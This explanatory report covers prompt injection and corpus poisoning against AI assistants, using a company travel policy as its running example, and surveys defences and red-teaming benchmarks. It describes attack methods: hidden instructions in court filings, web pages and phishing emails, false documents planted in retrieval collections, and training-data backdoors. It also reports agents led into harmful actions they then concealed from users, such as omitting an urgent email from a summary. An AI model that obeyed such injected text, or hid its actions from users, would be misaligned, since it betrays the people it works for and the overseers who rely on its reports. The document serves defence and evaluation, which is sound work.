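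In a Connecticut court case in July 2026, a man suing a medical company without a lawyer filed documents with tiny white text between the visible lines. The text instructed any AI system reviewing the filing to agree with him. The judge, Walter Spader, noticed unusual white space while reading the documents on paper, according to Bush and Gray (2026) in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*. The court was the apparent target, but the instructions could not have worked there because it does not use AI to process documents.

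Koebler (2026) reports in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* that the plaintiff called the text an audit of the court's systems. He argued that nobody would ever find the text if the court used no AI, and that the text would prove it if the court did. The judge rejected this argument because the filing contained a second, secret message that the other side could neither see nor answer. On 6 August he imposed what appears to be the first US sanction for a prompt injection aimed at a court. Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* explains that the plaintiff lost the right to file documents electronically but can still file on paper. Paper copies have no text layer, so scanning them mostly captures what a person can see.

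Criminals have begun to use the method too. In July 2026, the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, 2026). In October, another security company, Barracuda, described a phishing email with a password-protected attachment meant for the employee and hidden text meant to make an AI assistant present the email as genuine or urgent in its summary. Barracuda did not disclose how widespread the campaign was (Mascellino, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, 2026). Neither report establishes how often the method succeeds.

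### How common are real attacks?

The largest count so far covers public web pages. Khodayari's group searched about half of an October 2025 snapshot of the web, 1.2 billion addresses in all, for thousands of phrases typical of injected instructions, then checked the matches. They confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Searches of two other databases brought the total to 15,387. The researchers sorted these by apparent purpose, and some fit more than one category:

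| Apparent purpose | Instructions |
| --- | --- |
| Disrupting AI systems, for example by making them write nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Most of these instructions were closer to a deterrent than to an attack like EchoLeak. The website's own operators had added 78% of them, often to interfere with companies that collect text for AI systems. About 70% were in parts of a page that browsers never display, and 54 standard wordings accounted for 95% of the total. The 13 attempts to steal data were simple requests for secrets or for the product maker's instructions.

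Google reached a similar conclusion in April 2026 after searching snapshots from the same archive. Its researchers mostly found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and instructions meant to keep AI systems away. The few attempts to steal data were unsophisticated, and the researchers saw no sign that attackers had adopted the advanced methods published in 2025. But the number of malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the number could have been very small to begin with.

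Microsoft (2026) has also reported attempts to influence which sources AI assistants recommend. How well these attempts worked varied between products and changed as companies added protections. For the company with the travel policy, biased hotel recommendations may be a more common risk than stolen files, since many businesses would gain from them.

These counts probably miss many hidden instructions. Both searches looked for known phrases, so they could miss new wordings, and the one by Khodayari's group could also miss instructions in other languages. A website can also show hostile text only to AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else. Above all, the counts cover public web pages rather than the files that people upload. Nobody has published a comparable count for job applications, invoices, supplier contracts or private emails, where the sender often knows who will read the document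 and what they will use it to decide.

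## Can a false document mislead without giving any instruction, and would training be safer?

Suppose someone adds a page to the company's shared folder that falsely states the hotel limit in London is $450 a night. The page contains no hidden text or commands. When an employee asks about London, the search returns the page and the model answers "$450". Researchers use the term corpus poisoning for adding false documents to a collection so that the model gives wrong answers.

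The attack is hard to stop because the model has worked as intended. A filter for injected instructions won't catch "The limit in London is $450" because it looks just like a true sentence from the policy. An outdated file can cause the same error by accident, but an attacker can choose the wording, the number of copies and the questions to target.

According to Mu and colleagues, a poisoned text works only if the search returns it for the question and the model relies on it over the other passages and what it learned in training. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights, only a way to add text to the collection. An employee may already have one, and so may a stranger if the collection draws on public sources.

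### Five texts among millions

Zou, Geng and colleagues tested this in *PoisonedRAG* (2024; USENIX Security 2025), using a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. They picked 100 factual questions, chose a wrong answer for each, and added five false texts per question. Google's PaLM 2 then gave the chosen wrong answer 97% of the time. Beyond adding these texts, the attack required no access to the collection, the search software or the model.

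Five texts are about 0.0002% of that collection, which makes the attack look more surprising than it is. The system gave the model only five passages per question, and nearly all of them were false, so most of its sources agreed with each other. When the researchers retrieved 50 passages, about a tenth of them false, the attack still succeeded 41% of the time on another set of questions.

The attacker has to know the target question in advance. That is a weak safeguard for a travel policy, since anyone could guess that employees will ask about London hotels. The exact wording matters little. The attack still succeeded 87% of the time after GPT-4 rephrased the questions. The false texts changed none of the answers to 1,000 other questions, so a company that tested its assistant on a general sample of questions would probably not notice the attack.

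Zou and colleagues also planted instructions telling the model which answer to give. These succeeded 62% of the time, less often than false evidence did on the same test, partly because the search returned them less often.

### Results in stronger systems

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, repeated the test with GPT-4o mini and got a success rate of 62%, which they attribute mainly to the different model. They then added more texts with the correct answers to the collection. They also tested CorruptRAG, an attack designed to work with a single text per question, which presents the correct answer as outdated. These are the success rates:

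| Collection | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 62% | 88% |
| With more correct texts | 11% | 50% |
| With many more correct texts | 3% | 20% |

In the original collection, the search found only one correct text for most questions. The attacks did much worse when the search could find more true passages alongside the false ones. A company's travel policy is more like the original collection, because it may state the London limit only once.

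The persuasiveness of a false text also matters. In the middle row of the table, fewer than half of the retrieved passages were false under either attack, yet CorruptRAG succeeded more than four times as often as the other attack. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG in two versions. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, reports that with one added text per question, these succeeded 95% and 97% of the time on one standard set of questions.

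Working systems usually cut documents into chunks and re-rank the search results, steps that many early experiments left out. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, found that these steps reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate with GPT-4o from 88% to 13%. But when they adapted the attack to these steps, it succeeded 92% of the time, so the 13% figure is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who expects them. Their chunks were at most 512 characters long, far shorter than OpenAI's default of 800 tokens, and longer chunks might have disrupted the original attack less.

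How the system uses the passages also makes a large difference. Korn planted one CorruptRAG text for each of 921 questions and used GPT-5 mini throughout. The attack overturned 81.9% of the answers that were right without it in a plain retrieval system, which gave the model ten passages, and 24.4% in a design where the model wrote code to examine and compare all the text on a topic. Both designs were about 92% accurate without the attack.

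That is encouraging, but Korn did not adapt the attack to each design, and Nie's results show how much adapting it can matter. More elaborate designs can also introduce new failures. Korn's version of a system in which ten agents debate the passages gave no answer to 41.4% of the questions even when nobody had poisoned the collection.

### Filters and warnings

Some detectors look for poisoned passages by checking for search scores that differ unusually from the rest. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested such detectors on answers that contained the attacker's false claim. The detectors caught 59 of 60 cases when one of five passages was poisoned, but none of 96 when all five were, because there were no unpoisoned passages to compare them with.

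A prompt advising caution about unreliable evidence made the model more likely to endorse a false answer. On questions with one poisoned passage, it did so 35% of the time without the warning and 61% of the time with it. The warning did not identify the unreliable passage, and it may have made the model rely less on the true ones.

TrustRAG, a defence that filters out suspicious passages and then checks the rest against the model's own knowledge, did better. Dahal and Xiong's adapted version reduced endorsement from 35% to 11%. In the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, TrustRAG reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62% to 5%. But both tests used public facts that a model may have learned in training. A model has no such knowledge of a private hotel limit, so the check would probably help much less.

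### Answers that commit to nothing

An attacker may want to make the assistant useless instead of wrong. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, added one document per question that made models give fluent but uninformative answers. An employee who asked for the London hotel limit might read that limits depend on several factors and that sources differ, without getting a figure. The attack produced such answers over 79% of the time, and open refusals less than 15% of the time. Most of the models tested were small and old, such as Llama 2, so current ones may behave differently.

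This kind of attack is easy to overlook because the user will probably blame a gap in the files. It also exploits a model's usually desirable tendency to admit uncertainty when its sources conflict. Having the model name the conflicting files helps with outdated documents and also makes a planted one easier to find.

### Voting over passages

RobustRAG (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*) prevents one false passage from affecting how the model reads the others. The model answers from each passage separately, or from small groups of passages, and the system then combines the answers. For multiple-choice questions, it can take a vote.

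Suppose the search returns five passages about London hotels, one of them poisoned. Three genuine passages lead the model to answer $300, and the fourth, which gives only the general limit, leads it to answer $180. The attacker's best move is to add a second vote for $180, but $300 still wins by three votes to two. If three of the five passages are poisoned and the two genuine ones support $300, the attacker's answer of $450 wins by three votes to two.

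Let n₁ be the number of genuine votes for the leading answer, n₂ the number for the runner-up, and m the number of poisoned passages. The attacker cannot change the result if

n₁ − n₂ > m

With one poisoned passage, the lead is 3 − 1 = 2, which is greater than the number of poisoned passages. With three, the lead is 2 − 0 = 2, which is smaller. If m of the five passages are poisoned, the lead is at most 5 − m, even when all the genuine passages agree, so the vote can withstand at most two poisoned passages.

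When the condition holds, the guarantee covers any text the attacker could write, including injected instructions, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. However, the guarantee depends on an assumption about how many retrieved passages are poisoned. It also doesn't ensure that the genuine passages are correct, so a typing error in the company's own policy can still be the majority answer in the vote.

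The guarantee fails when only one true passage holds the answer. If the other genuine passages are about trains and breakfast, the model should abstain on those. The vote is then tied, with one for $300 and one for $450. Without the false passage, the correct answer would lead by only 1, which is not greater than m = 1. Xiang and colleagues point out that even a person could not reliably tell which answer was right from the passages alone.

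Overlapping chunks don't solve this. They may give the true sentence two votes, but the false page can have overlapping chunks too. A vote therefore works better if it counts independent sources, so that someone who uploads three files doesn't get three votes. Signatures and upload records can help establish which files have the same origin.

Most questions need written answers, which are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword and keeps the common ones. The model then writes a final answer from those keywords without seeing the passages again.

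The researchers tested RobustRAG with ten passages from Google Search, one of them poisoned. With Mistral 7B, they could guarantee a correct response to 71% of multiple-choice questions and to between 26% and 38% of questions requiring short written answers, depending on the questions and the method. RobustRAG also reduced the success rate of actual attacks from over 90% in the worst cases to 15% or less. It took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval and usually reduced accuracy only slightly.

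In the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, RobustRAG only halved PoisonedRAG's success rate, from 62% to 31%. Nearly every retrieved passage in that test was false, so RobustRAG's guarantee did not apply.

Reading passages separately also makes it harder to answer questions that depend on several of them. For example, a model asked whether a $280 room in London needs a manager's approval may answer no if it is given only the passage with the $300 limit. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones, but they did not test this.

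### Poisoned training data

Fine-tuning removes the search step, so a false page cannot affect an answer minutes after someone uploads it. But if the page is in the folder when the company trains its model, it becomes training data. The methods that teach facts best could then make things worse, because software that writes hundreds of varied texts about each file will also write them about the false page.

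An attacker may need surprisingly few documents to influence a model through its training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. They planted a backdoor that made the models write nonsense only when the input contained a certain phrase.

About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, these documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. Many researchers had expected an attacker to need a fixed share of the data, which would have made larger models harder to poison. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the team fine-tuned existing models.

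The experiment shows that adding more clean documents may not dilute an attack, and that ordinary tests can miss one, because a model with such a backdoor behaves normally until someone uses the trigger phrase. It does not show that 250 documents can teach a model a false hotel limit. No clean document contradicted the backdoor, because none contained the phrase, whereas clean documents would contradict a false limit by giving the true one. The experiment also tested no model with more than 13 billion weights.

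### Damage from honest training data

Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe when nobody has planted anything in the training data. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary, harmless instructions and answers, and the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from about 5% to over 30%. Mixing in safety examples reduced the damage but did not remove it. When the researchers deliberately trained the model on harmful examples, ten of them, at a cost of less than $0.20, made it comply with almost any harmful request.

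Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found that narrow training can change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class, so the apparent intent behind the code seems to have mattered more than the code itself.

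A travel policy is nothing like deliberately insecure code, so Betley's result is no reason to expect hostile answers from a model trained on a travel policy. Qi's harmless instructions are more similar to such a policy, although they were not plain documents and the models were from 2023. A company that fine-tunes a model should therefore repeat its safety tests afterwards, even if it trusts every file.

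Retrieval avoids this kind of lasting change because it doesn't alter the model's weights. But Mu and colleagues cite research in which adding retrieval made a model less safe in some cases.

### The two routes compared

A false document does different damage depending on how the company uses it:

| | Retrieval | Fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persistence | Until someone deletes the file, its chunks and any saved answers | Until the company replaces the model or removes the adapter |
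| Detection | A log can show which passages the model received | There is no passage to inspect, and tests have to ask the right question |
| Reach | People whose questions retrieve the file and who have permission to read it | Potentially everyone who uses the model |
| Removal | Delete the file and update the index | Find the file and its rewrites, then train again without them |

A false document can mislead more people through training than through retrieval, because retrieval can restrict who sees a document's contents and model weights can't. If only five managers may read a folder, a false page in it can mislead only those five through retrieval, but a model trained on that page can mislead anyone who uses it.

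Fine-tuning may seem safer because the company controls when training happens, but that alone does not reduce the average exposure. Suppose a false file stays in the folder for 9 days before someone notices it, and the company trains a new model from the original weights every 90 days. With retrieval, the assistant can give the false answer for 9 days. With fine-tuning, there is a 10% chance that the training falls within those 9 days, but the model can then give the false answer for 90 days. The average is again

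0.10 × 90 = 9 days

More generally, if the file stays for t days and the company trains every T days, where t is less than T, the average is (t/T) · T = t days. This assumes that one file is enough to teach the false answer, that the company waits for the next scheduled training, and that the timing is random. An attacker who knows the training date can add the file the day before, and the false answer will then last the full 90 days.

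Careful review before each training run would make a fine-tuned model less likely to learn from a false document. The company could also review files before they enter a search index, but people who upload documents usually expect to use them at once. If a false page gets past the review, retrieval has the clearer advantage, because the company can delete the page the same day and use the log to warn every employee whose question retrieved it.

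## How well do current models resist injected instructions?

A company can delete a hostile file only after someone notices it. Until then, a hidden instruction in a hotel's price list does no harm if the assistant ignores it and keeps comparing prices. Models' measured reliability at this depends heavily on the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports attack success rates, meaning the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The rate was 0.1% in a test with a fixed set of known attacks and 57% in a test with an attacking program that had trained on the test scenarios.

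### Telling the model which text to trust

The easiest defence is to mark the untrusted text. Microsoft's spotlighting method changes a document before the model reads it and explains the change in the prompt. The simplest version puts a marker at each end of the document. Another replaces every space with an unusual character, so that the model can recognise any part of the document as untrusted, even a sentence from the middle. A third converts the whole document into a code of letters and digits, which only capable models can read reliably.

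Spotlighting needs no training, but an attacker who can guess the end marker can put a fake one in the file and follow it with text that seems to come from the user. Random markers make this harder. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that imitating markers and formatting was among the most successful strategies against both GPT and Claude models.

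Model makers also train their models to rank instructions by source. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes the aim as getting models to put the most trusted instructions first, whether these come from safety policies, developers, users or information found online. In early work, researchers split requests into smaller instructions, such as "write a poem" and "use Spanish", and placed them at different levels of trust. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow all the instructions when they were compatible and, when two conflicted, to answer as if it had never seen the less trusted one.

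OpenAI later trained GPT-5 Mini on a dataset of such conflicts, with new attacks generated during training. Its average score on 16 tests of this ability rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. But ranking instructions mainly helps when they conflict. The hidden sixth problem in Howard's algebra quiz didn't contradict anything the user had asked for, so it is unclear what a model that ranked instructions perfectly should have done with it.

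StruQ, a method by Chen and colleagues, separates the user's request from the document. Software puts each after a reserved marker and deletes any imitation of those markers from the document. The researchers then fine-tune the model on examples in which the document contains commands and the correct answer ignores them. Because the model learns this separation from training, it is less strict than the separation of commands and data in a database.

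Their later method, SecAlign, also shows the model what not to do. For each input x with an injected command, the training data contains a good answer y₊, which does what the user asked, and a bad answer y₋, which obeys the command. Training lowers

L(θ) = −log σ( β · log[p(y₊ | x; θ) / p(y₊ | x; θ₀)] − β · log[p(y₋ | x; θ) / p(y₋ | x; θ₀)] )

Here θ₀ are the weights before this training, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more probable and the bad one less so.

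Dziemian's group tested 13 models, and attackers succeeded against Meta's SecAlign 70B more often than against the GPT and Claude models. The test did not include the same model without SecAlign training, so the result doesn't show that the training fails.

### Training against an artificial attacker

A model that trains on a fixed list of attacks may learn to resist only those. In adversarial training, the attacks change as the model improves. Roughly, the goal is to find weights θ that minimise

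max P(attack a succeeds; θ), taken over all attacks a

Researchers can't try every attack, so they need a good way to search for the worst ones. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a language model trained to do this. In each scenario, GPT-Red controls part of what a target model reads, such as a passage in a local file or the body of an email. GPT-Red earns a reward when the target makes the intended mistake. The target earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. If it didn't have to complete the task, it could do well by refusing to read files at all. Both models train at the same time, so GPT-Red has to find new attacks when the old ones stop working and no longer earn rewards.

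OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers on a copy of the scenarios from Dziemian's study. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios. Against GPT-5.1, it found a successful attack in 84% of them, while the humans found one in 13%. A model that resists human testers may therefore still have many weaknesses. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and to cancel another customer's order.

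OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. One type of attack, which imitates the model's own reasoning, worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no loss of ability on ordinary tasks.

The 0.05% figure is a poor guide to the risk from an uploaded file. GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks by GPT-Red, the same system that tested it, although the test scenarios were new. The figure also covers only direct injections, which reach the model through the chat rather than through a file or website. OpenAI reports accuracy above 97% on several tests of indirect injections, so failure rates on those tests could still be close to 3%.

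Other summaries of OpenAI's results show the same gap. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that attacks succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and outside content. According to the AI security vendor NeuralTrust, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 for resisting injections through connectors, which link a model to services such as email, but 0.910 when the model called functions in other software. Måløy's attack on Copilot in Word also worked with GPT-5.6.

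Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that the newer GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections, which are in the chat, and 97.13% of indirect ones, which are in text from outside, such as a price list. The model therefore failed to resist 1 in 10,000 direct injections and about 1 in 35 indirect ones.

### Checking text before the model acts on it

A separate classifier can block incoming text that looks like an injected instruction. Detecting these instructions is difficult because the same sentence can be normal in one document and suspicious in another. For example, "Send a copy to your manager" is normal in a travel policy but suspicious in a hotel's price list.

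In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, Rai (2026) trained a classifier with about half a billion weights to detect injected instructions by reading the user's question and the retrieved text together. It caught 99.4% of the attacks in the test and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the harmless passages. A filter that looked for typical phrases caught 68.8% of the attacks. Meta's Prompt Guard caught 90.0% but also flagged 69.0% of the harmless passages, which would probably make it impractical for a company to use.

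Rai also tested 120 pairs in which the same sentence was harmless in one passage and hostile in another. The new classifier labelled both passages correctly in 75% of the pairs, compared with 17.5% for the phrase filter, so it was using the surrounding text.

Even a 2.6% false alarm rate is a problem when attacks are rare. Let h be the share of passages that contain an attack, R the share of attacks the classifier catches, and F the share of harmless passages it flags. Then

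share of alarms that are real = hR / (hR + (1 − h)F)

If 1 passage in 1,000 contains an attack, 3.7% of alarms are real, or about 26 false alarms for each real one. Whoever handles the alarms may soon start to ignore them. The false alarm rate may be lower in practice, since many of Rai's harmless test passages contained instructions, unlike an ordinary page about breakfast times.

The catch rate may be lower too, because the same language model wrote the training and test passages, and nobody tried to design an attack to get past the classifier. The classifier caught almost none of the false documents from PoisonedRAG, which contain no instructions.

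Many of Anthropic's products use classifiers that the company calls probes. The probes inspect what a tool returns, such as a web page or the contents of a file, before the model acts on it.

### What a public competition found

The competition that Dziemian's group analysed is the largest public test described here. Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing for AI, organised it with government institutes and several model makers, and offered $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded.

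In each scenario, the model had a normal task and the participant could write one part of what the model read. For example, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. An attacker who controlled a single marketing email got the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looked ordinary, so the user had no reason to look further.

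In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. The researchers required concealment because users rarely read the long record of an agent's actions. By this standard, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The models performed harmful actions more often than these figures suggest. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those cases also met the rules on the final answer:

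0.16 × 0.53 ≈ 0.085

For Opus 4.5, only about 24% of harmful actions met those rules. Dividing the 0.5% attack success rate by 0.24 gives a harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. These figures are approximate because a few scenarios applied only one of the two checks. Part of the low attack success rate therefore comes from how often Opus 4.5's answers revealed the attack. Revealing it helps a user who can still mark an email as unread, but helps little if the assistant has already sent a file to a stranger.

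Participants continued to make successful attacks at a fairly steady rate throughout the competition. By the end, they had succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The researchers also reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 worked on the other competition models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. In one group of 63 nearly identical attacks, the attackers told the model it was in a simulation. These attacks worked on 9 models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Companies that use different models can therefore share the same weakness. The researchers concluded that training won't be enough and that developers also need to limit what a system may do.

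A more capable model is not necessarily safer. Attack success rates were only weakly related to models' scores on a difficult science test, and the relation could have been due to chance. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), makes the same point and recommends comparing models directly on security.

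The competition's rates are hard to apply to an ordinary office. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which made their task easier than a real attacker's. But the rates include every failed experiment, whereas a real attacker would start with what had already worked. Most of the models also ran without their reasoning mode. In the one direct comparison, with Kimi K2, reasoning lowered the success rate of the repeated attacks from 35% to 30%.

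### One attempt or fifteen

Gray Swan has since turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark. The 2026 version that Anthropic used has 1,804 attacks, selected because they worked on several models. Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
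| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the Claude models without probes, while the other developers' public services may have had extra protection.

If every attempt had the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

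1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For Fable 5, with p = 0.006 and k = 15, this gives 8.6%, but the measured figure was 6.5%, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If attacks worked 5% of the time in 12% of the scenarios and never in the rest, the average for a single attempt would still be 0.12 × 0.05 = 0.6%. After 15 attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 54% in the weak scenarios and zero elsewhere. The average would then be 6.4%, close to the measured figure.

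A model with a low average failure rate can therefore still be unsafe on a particular task. If filling in supplier forms were one of the weak scenarios, a company that used its assistant mostly for that task would face a 54% chance of failure after 15 attempts, rather than the average of 6.5%.

Attack success rates also vary by setting. With Fable 5.1, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time when the model worked by looking at a screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it used other tools. In the earlier competition, tool use was the most vulnerable setting overall, so results from one setting or year are weak evidence about another.

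### Attackers that adapt

Gray Swan's benchmark is static, meaning it uses a fixed list of attacks. A developer can train a model to resist known attacks without making it resist new ones. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to how the model or its defences behave. According to Dziemian and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that adaptive attacks could easily get past defences that had reported attack success rates of zero.

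To approximate a persistent attacker, Anthropic used Shade, an attacking program from Gray Swan. Shade had trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, and then made 200 attempts at each scenario against the newer ones. Gray Swan later built a stronger version, which trained for longer and on more varied attacks. These are the results for three models with reasoning switched on. Each cell gives the share of successful attempts, then the number of scenarios with at least one success:

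| Attacker | Model | Without probes | With probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shade | Fable 5.1 | 9.26%, 31 of 40 | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Shade | Opus 5 | 2.68%, 27 of 40 | 0.39%, 11 of 40 |
| Shade | Sonnet 5 | 0.30%, 7 of 40 | 0.09%, 5 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade | Fable 5.1 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade | Opus 5 | 90.93%, 40 of 40 | 18.21%, 40 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade | Sonnet 5 | 19.47%, 36 of 40 | 15.76%, 35 of 40 |

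The success rate of injection attacks against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% when only the attacker changed. A low rate can therefore mean that the model is robust or just that the attacker was weak.

The probes stopped more than three quarters of the attempts against Fable 5.1 that would otherwise have succeeded, with either attacker. But against the stronger attacker, the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 38 to 36. An attacker with 200 tries needs only one success, so the probes mainly help against attackers who get few attempts or who risk discovery with each one. Anthropic considers the test far harsher than real conditions, since real attackers can't practise on the exact task and repeated attempts attract attention.

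Most of the answers in the "Fable 5.1" rows came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Another of Anthropic's classifiers, meant to prevent misuse for hacking, sends suspicious requests to that model. With the original Shade, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response, including all those where an attack succeeded. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, or in the 2,826 it answered with the stronger attacker.

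If those requests were typical, zero successes in 2,826 would put the true rate below about 0.1% at the 95% confidence level, but they may not have been, because the classifier could have diverted the most effective attacks. Users get the whole system, not the bare model, so the higher figure is fairer for a coding product. A safeguard against one danger appears to have increased another here, and Anthropic is working on how its classifiers interact.

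The fallback also complicates comparisons over time. In June 2026, Anthropic reported an adaptive coding rate of 0.41% for Fable 5, according to Digital Applied (2026). In September it reported 9.70% for the same model. The September test was the first of its kind to include the fallback, which handled 99% of Fable 5's requests. The fallback can't fully explain the increase, because Opus 4.8's June rate was only 2.09%. The attacker or the test settings probably changed as well.

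Progress has been clearer in tests where the model works by looking at a screen. In February 2026, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6%, according to VentureBeat. In September, Shade succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1. The attacks may have differed, but differences between the tests are unlikely to explain such a large gap on their own.

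Anthropic's browser test falls between static and adaptive. Testers developed attacks for 110 scenarios against the older Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused those attacks on newer models. The attacks succeeded in 2.64% of attempts against Fable 5.1 without safeguards, and in none when the probes and a second classifier that checks the model's actions were added. The testers couldn't revise their attacks against those safeguards, so the zero is less reassuring than it would be if they had been able to.

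### Which tests resemble an uploaded file?

An employee who uploads a price list and asks a question about it is in a different position from a programmer whose agent edits code. These tests vary in how close they come to the employee's case:

| Test | Where the hostile text is | Who runs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | The chat | OpenAI, on its own models |
| Public competition | Emails, code files, web pages and other tool results | Gray Swan, with model makers and governments |
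| Shade coding test | Material that a coding agent reads | Gray Swan, for Anthropic |
| Browser test | Web pages | Anthropic, on its own models |
| FrontierBreach | Material for long office tasks | PromptArmor, a security company |

The last one is probably the closest. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* starts from GDPval, a collection of realistic professional tasks, and adds attacks based on ones the company has found in real products. A task might be to analyse a portfolio of bonds and recommend a trading strategy. The attacker's aims include stealing data and installing ransomware, so the test says little about milder goals such as a biased hotel recommendation. It covers several newer models:

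| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error (95%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 points |

The margins of error are too wide to rank models with similar results. Gemini 4 Carbon did better than Claude Fable 5.2 on this test, but it may be no better than Gemini 4 Argon. The drop from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is much larger than those margins. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, failed half the time, so a company that runs an open model on its own computers to keep its files private may face a greater risk from injected instructions.

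GPT-5.6 Sol has an attack success rate of 33.3% here and 0.05% against GPT-Red's direct injections. The tests differ in where the attack arrives, its goal, and whether the model had trained against the attacker. The tests' makers also have opposite interests. PromptArmor sells protection against these attacks and advertises FrontierBreach as having the highest success rates on models from every provider. OpenAI and Anthropic sell the models and benefit from low rates. Gray Swan sells testing to model makers, so it needs both convincing attacks and satisfied customers. These interests don't make the numbers false, but each company chose which attacks to run and which results to put first.

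A company can learn more about its own risk by testing its own assistant. It can put harmless instructions, such as to mention a certain word, into copies of its usual files and check whether the assistant obeys. If none of n independent tests succeeds, the true rate for attacks of that kind is probably below

3 / n

at the 95% confidence level. With 300 tests, that is 1%. This could overstate the danger of theft, since the test instructions are harmless. It could also understate it, because an employee who writes 300 test instructions in an afternoon is a much weaker attacker than Shade.

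## Can a system be built so that an injected instruction does little harm?

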